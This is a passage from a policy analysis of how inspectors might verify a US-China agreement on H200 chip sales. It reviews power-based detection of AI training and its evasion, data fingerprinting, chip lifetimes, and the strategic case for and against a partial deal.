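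Several recent experiments suggest this could be possible. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200. From five seconds of electrical current readings, their software correctly identified 97% of the time whether the chip was training an AI model, running one or doing other work. They then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The best disguise mixed small training updates into other work, and the software detected it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in power during each update raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

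In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the chip doing only the work its operator had declared and had the software flag anything else, rather than teaching the software to recognise training. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, typically after three seconds.

This method depends on an honest initial recording. If an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the software learns to accept training. In Kimpson's tests, adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration data made the system completely miss one kind of hidden training. The system also raised no alarm on the declared work, so inspectors would have had no warning that it was failing.

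False alarms are another difficulty. The system raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, because large training runs use many chips. But a test on one chip can't show how well that would work.

A meter on the whole building's electricity supply would be simpler. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of the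 disguised runs. In small tests, this disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model.

These results come from simulated data, not a real data centre. Other computing work with a similar pattern of power use can also trigger the meter, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from tasks such as climate simulation.

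### What inspectors could verify today

Even a perfect sensor would not be enough to verify the illustrative agreement, because the agreement allows civilian training. Inspectors would often see a listed data centre training a model and would have to find out what the model was for. None of these experiments tested whether sensors could distinguish a shopping model from a military one. The sensors would be most useful in data centres whose operators had declared that they would only run existing models.

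To check what a data centre trains, inspectors would need some record of the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would copy all the data entering and leaving a data centre and store a timestamped digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show, without revealing everything, that the declared work matched the fingerprints. So far the device exists only as an outline.

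*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assesses six ways to monitor the use of thousands of chips over several months. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and physical sensors such as power meters. The paper concludes that operators could probably get round all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using these with little preparation, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. Chinese employees would take a serious risk by reporting their own government to foreign inspectors.

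At present, inspectors could count the chips in a listed data centre, check their serial numbers and measure the building's power use. They could probably detect large, undisguised training runs in a data centre that was supposed to do none. In the comparison with nuclear safeguards, the data centre corresponds to the reactor and the trained models to its plutonium. Inspectors could not yet establish with confidence which models a determined operator had trained, or that no copy had left the building.

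### When the chips age or the supply stops

India agreed that safeguards would last as long as the material or equipment was useful for nuclear purposes. It is hard to say when a chip would stop being useful in the equivalent sense, and companies may lose interest in an old chip long before it becomes harmless. In a few years an H200 will be slow compared with newer chips, but better training methods will let it produce more capable models than it can now. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the work that takes 1,000 chips 47 days today will, three years from now, take the same chips less than two days.

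Inspections should therefore continue until the operator destroys each chip or returns it to the seller, and inspectors would need to see any broken chips. Otherwise an operator could report that a few thousand chips had burned out and move them somewhere else.

The supply of chips could also stop, as it did when Nvidia ended its shipments in November 2026. If a halt in supply ended China's obligations, an American company could accidentally release China from inspections. But China would hardly agree to keep its own chips under inspection forever in return for deliveries that might last a year. India and the United States addressed a similar problem with the phrase "corrective measures", which they left undefined.

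A clearer rule would treat the two kinds of chip separately. Imported chips would stay under inspection permanently. Chinese chips in listed data centres would stay under inspection as long as the United States continued to offer the quota, even if Beijing refused to let its companies buy. Washington would know that ending the sales would also end the inspections of Chinese chips.

### What a cut-off would achieve

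After three years, China would have bought 2.7 million H200s. If it then broke the agreement, the United States could stop the next delivery. At today's rate of production, that would cut China's yearly supply of new chips from 2 million H100-equivalents to 1.1 million. China would keep the 2.7 million chips and every model it had trained on them.

That penalty would matter to a government that wanted its companies to stay close to the best American models, because models soon become outdated and the next one usually needs more chips. It would matter much less to a government that had already trained the model it wanted, such as one good at cyberattacks.

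The penalty will also shrink if China makes more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but it could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. The quota would then equal 5% to 8% of Huawei's output, so losing it would be a very small penalty.

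The renewable digital permits that Belfield describes would preserve more leverage but would confirm China's fear of "back doors". Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such controls. That might reassure China, but if China were one of those parties, it could veto the use of the controls against itself.

### The case for a partial agreement

The first benefit would be better information about China's computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents, and its estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from about 190,000 to 1.3 million. American officials may have better figures, but inspectors would still learn a good deal by counting the chips in China's main commercial data centres. They would also learn which monitoring methods worked outside a laboratory.

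Nuclear history partly supports starting small. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems had developed from weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all the nuclear facilities in a country, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their more important long-range ones. Baker recommends building an incomplete system for AI in advance, with legal powers that would let governments close its gaps quickly if they became worried enough. Secrecy need not prevent this, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

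The agreement might also keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese companies now supply more than half of the domestic market, but Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. Epoch AI points out that when export controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, they find faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them. A developer with enough Nvidia H200s would have less reason to help Huawei in this way.

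### The case against it

According to Baker's history, early nuclear inspections of declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones. An agreement limited to listed data centres would have the same weakness by design. American politicians might cite clean inspection reports as evidence that China was behaving well, even though the reports would cover only the places where China had least to hide.

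China would also gain a great deal, because the quota would increase its yearly supply of new computing power by about 80% and help most with training, where its own chips are weakest. Huawei currently produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, so refusing to sell would preserve a large American advantage for at least a few years.

China might never develop the hoped-for dependence on imported chips. Beijing has already limited H200 imports to protect its own manufacturers, and analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. China could use the imported chips while it needed them and leave the agreement once Huawei could replace them.

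The stronger case depends on what the United States would do without an agreement. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved about as many chips as the yearly quota, with no foreign inspectors in the data centres. If it is going to sell the chips anyway, it should ask for inspections in return, because even weak ones would be better than none. If it would otherwise refuse to sell, 900,000 chips a year is a lot to give in return for inspecting only what China chooses to list, unless China also accepts a limit on what it leaves off the list.

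A much smaller trial would avoid most of this dilemma. The United States could sell 50,000 chips for two or three listed data centres, and the sale could free at most 50,000 Chinese chips for other uses. Inspectors would learn nearly as much about sensors, false alarms and access as they would under the full quota. But Beijing has left twelve times as many H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so it may not be willing to admit any inspectors in exchange for 50,000 chips.
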